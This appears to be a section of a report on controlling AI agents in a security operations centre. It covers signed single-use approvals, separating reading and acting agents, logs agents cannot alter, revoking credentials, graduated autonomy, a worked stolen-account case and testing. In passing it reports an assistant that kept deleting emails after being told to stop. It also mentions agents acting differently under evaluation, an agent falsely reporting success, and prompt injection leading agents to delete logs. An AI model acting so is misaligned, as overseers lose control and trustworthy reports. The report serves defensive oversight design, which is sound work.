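An approval is weak if it covers more than the analyst meant to allow. If an analyst clicks "allow" for one account but the system lets the agent keep disabling accounts for the next hour, the agent could disable fifty. The Five Eyes agencies recommend cryptographically signing authorised commands, and a team can use the signature to tie an approval to one action.

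Software outside the agent writes each approval request in a fixed form, such as "disable the accountant's account, once, within ten minutes, case 4127", and calculates a short code from it. After the analyst approves the request, the system signs the code. When the agent sends its command, the policy service recalculates the code from that command. If the agent has changed the account, the codes differ and the service rejects the command. It also rejects a second use of the same approval. The description the analyst sees has to come from the command itself, because one written by the agent could repeat an intruder's false claims.

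This ensures that the system does what the analyst approved, but the analyst may still approve the wrong thing, especially when requests are frequent. NIST compares habitually clicking "allow" to attacks in which a criminal floods someone's phone with sign-in prompts until they accept one. An agent's requests can also become a way to collect secrets, so an approval screen should never ask for a password.

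One remedy NIST mentions is approving a plan of several actions at once. An analyst could let the agent disable the accountant's account and sign out all her devices with one click. This reduces the number of approval requests, but the analyst approves the later steps before seeing what the earlier ones reveal.

American officials disagree about how often a person must be involved. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies with shrinking staff and contracts could keep a person at every step, and preferred restricted privileges, continuous monitoring and reports from the tools afterwards. The two positions are closer if agencies first sort actions by risk, because a staff shortage is a much better reason to skip approval for reading a log than for deleting one.

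### Separation of duties

Banks have long required one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. The agencies recommend a similar division between AI agents, with separate roles for planning, reading information and carrying out actions. They also want agents barred from changing their own privileges.

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts helps against prompt injection. David C cites a rule from an online discussion that an agent processing somebody's text should have no more rights than that person. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the stolen-account agent from acting, since intruders write some of what it reads. The team could instead give the logs to a reading agent that has no power to act, and let it pass only a few fixed fields, such as the account, time, country and device, to the acting agent. Planted text might still make the reading agent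 fill in the wrong country, but it could not give the acting agent a new instruction.

The agencies suggest requiring agreement among several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same log may make the same mistake, so the second agent should see different evidence, or at least run on a different model.

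The same principle applies to staff. An analyst who can both approve an action and edit the policy could remove the approval requirement on a busy night, so policy changes should require a second person.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an update agent with broad write access to a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both and nothing checks whether the insider may order a deletion.

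The agencies recommend running agents in an environment with no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Because the agent can't write to the logs, the policy service and the account system should record its actions. NIST's principles also call for a record that makes tampering visible. One way to do this is to include in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks every code after it. A copy stored elsewhere protects against someone deleting the whole log.

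A protected log lets investigators find out later what happened, provided they can find the relevant entries, but it doesn't prevent harm. The agencies warn that agents produce very large logs with much repetition, and that when several agents work together, it can be hard to trace which one caused an error. If a bank's agent reads SARs, its log needs the same protection as the SARs.

### Pausing an agent and undoing its work

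An agent may not follow an instruction to stop. One assistant kept deleting a Meta executive's emails after being asked to stop. Revoking an agent's credentials is more reliable because all the agent's later requests then fail, whether or not it cooperates.

Before an AI agent can be stopped, a person or an automated system has to notice the problem. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* reports on a December panel of security vendors. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate argued that an analyst who investigates an alert and steps in by hand may be too slow. Appgate has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing a switch that automatically quarantines an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. Such a switch also produces false alarms, and the panel saw a case for keeping a person in charge of the shutdown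 for critical systems.

Pausing an agent can leave work half finished. If the team stops the agent after it has ended an intruder's session but before anyone has disabled the account, the intruder can sign in again. The team therefore has to hand the case to a named analyst as soon as it pauses the agent, along with a list of what the agent has already done.

Undoing an agent's actions also takes preparation. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return to one that worked. Data the agent has changed must be restored from separate backups. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, so backups are useful only if the agent's credentials cannot reach them. Some effects can't be undone, such as tipping off the café owner by freezing her card.

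### Autonomy that widens or shrinks with results

The agencies advise starting an agent with little access and independence, then using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. An agent might first recommend ending sessions, then end them with approval, and later end them without it.

Evidence that an agent can be trusted to act alone builds up most slowly for serious actions, where the team needs it most, because those actions are rare. Suppose the team will let the agent disable accounts without approval only when it is 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's requests are wrong. The team would need to see about 300 requests in a row with no mistakes. An agent that asks to end 40 sessions a day would reach 300 in eight days, but one that asks to disable 20 accounts a month would need 15 months.

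The team should also base the count on what the later investigation found, because an analyst's approval does not show that the request was correct. The count should start again, at least in part, after a change of model, prompt or tool. The agencies add that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation than in ordinary use, so results from live cases with approval are better evidence than results from a test.

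A team should take autonomy away from an agent faster than it grants it. The team could decide in advance that if the agent wrongly disables two accounts in a month, it must go back to asking for approval every time. Two mistakes are weak statistical evidence, but restoring approval takes the team only a few minutes per case while it investigates.

### A stolen staff account, step by step

At two in the morning, an alert reports a sign-in to the accountant's account from a country where she has never worked.

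1. The case system gives the agent a credential that covers only this account for 30 minutes. The agent may read the sign-in log, end sessions and ask to disable the account.
2. The agent reads the log and finds that the session has copied 400 files.
3. It asks to end the session. The policy service checks the agent, the account, the case and the number of earlier attempts, then accepts. The intruder loses access at 02:01.
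4. The intruder still has the password and signs in again at 02:03. The agent ends that session too.
5. The agent asks to disable the account. The analyst on duty sees the exact command and the original log entries, telephones the accountant, wakes her, and approves at 02:09.
6. The account system disables the account and records it. In the morning, staff give the accountant a new password and restore her access.

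The table shows what could go wrong and what would stop it.

| Error | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text tells the agent to delete log entries | The agent has no right to delete, and the log system refuses | Planted text may still influence the actions it is allowed to take |
| The agent picks a colleague with the same surname | The credential covers only the account in the alert | The alert may name the wrong account |
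| The agent gets stuck and ends sessions repeatedly | The policy service stops it after three in an hour | An innocent employee has to sign in four times |
| The agent tries to disable the account without asking | The policy service finds no approval | The intruder may keep working while the request waits |
| The agent changes the target after approval | The codes do not match | The analyst may have approved the wrong account |
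| The agent uses the credential for something else the next day | The credential has expired | The agent could misuse it within the 30 minutes |
| The agent reports that it disabled the account when the command failed | The account system's own log shows no change | Somebody has to compare the two |

If the planted text convinced the agent that the sign-in was legitimate, no permission check would help, because the agent would make no forbidden request and the intruder would carry on. The team therefore has to treat closing the alert as an action too, and deny the agent permission to do it. If the agent has not asked to disable the account within ten minutes, the alert should go to an analyst, with the log but without the agent's conclusion.

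The wait for approval is the other weak point. In the example it lasts a few minutes, and the agent can end only one more session before it reaches its limit. The fastest intruders could spread to other machines in that time. The operators should decide in advance what happens if the analyst does not answer by, say, 02:15. The system could call a second analyst, or disable the account without approval if it belongs to an ordinary employee who is not due at work until the morning. Under the earlier rule for weighing mistakes against delay, disabling ordinary accounts at night may not need approval.

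### Owners, changes, incidents and tests

These controls become less effective unless somebody maintains them. The agencies want organisations to define who owns the risk of an agent and who is responsible for its errors. For the stolen-account agent, the head of the SOC might own the agent and its results, while somebody in identity management owns its permissions. If the owner is vague, such as "the AI team", nobody will know whether to revoke the credential when a problem occurs at night.

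Change control prevents informal changes to the agent. The owner should record each change, have someone else review it and rerun the permission tests, because a new model version or a newly connected calendar tool can matter as much as a new permission. The agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry of agents with the agents that are running. If the registry lists 14 agents and the logs show 17, someone has to find out who started the other three.

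Staff need to know when to report an incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents. A firm should also record near misses. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of refused requests may be the first sign of an attack. In the stolen-account case, the refused deletion should itself raise an alert.

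Independent testers should attack the controls as well as check their settings. They can plant instructions in test logs, ask the agent to exceed its permissions, replay an old approval and see whether anyone responds to the alert. The agencies recommend regular penetration tests of agents and outside reviews of systems with powerful privileges. They also admit that current agent tests may give different results after small changes in wording and may only partly capture real conditions.

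There is little evidence that the full set of controls reduces losses. The Five Eyes guidance gives no measured effect for any of them. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. This suggests that failures are common, but the survey does not compare firms with and without these controls. A firm could produce better evidence by counting how many requests its policy service refused and how many of those would have caused harm.

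NIST also has no finished catalogue to test against, because it is still adapting SP 800-53, its standard list of security controls, to AI. The title of the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, uses the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. In October 2026, the page still listed the versions for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals, and the only draft available was an outline for predictive models.
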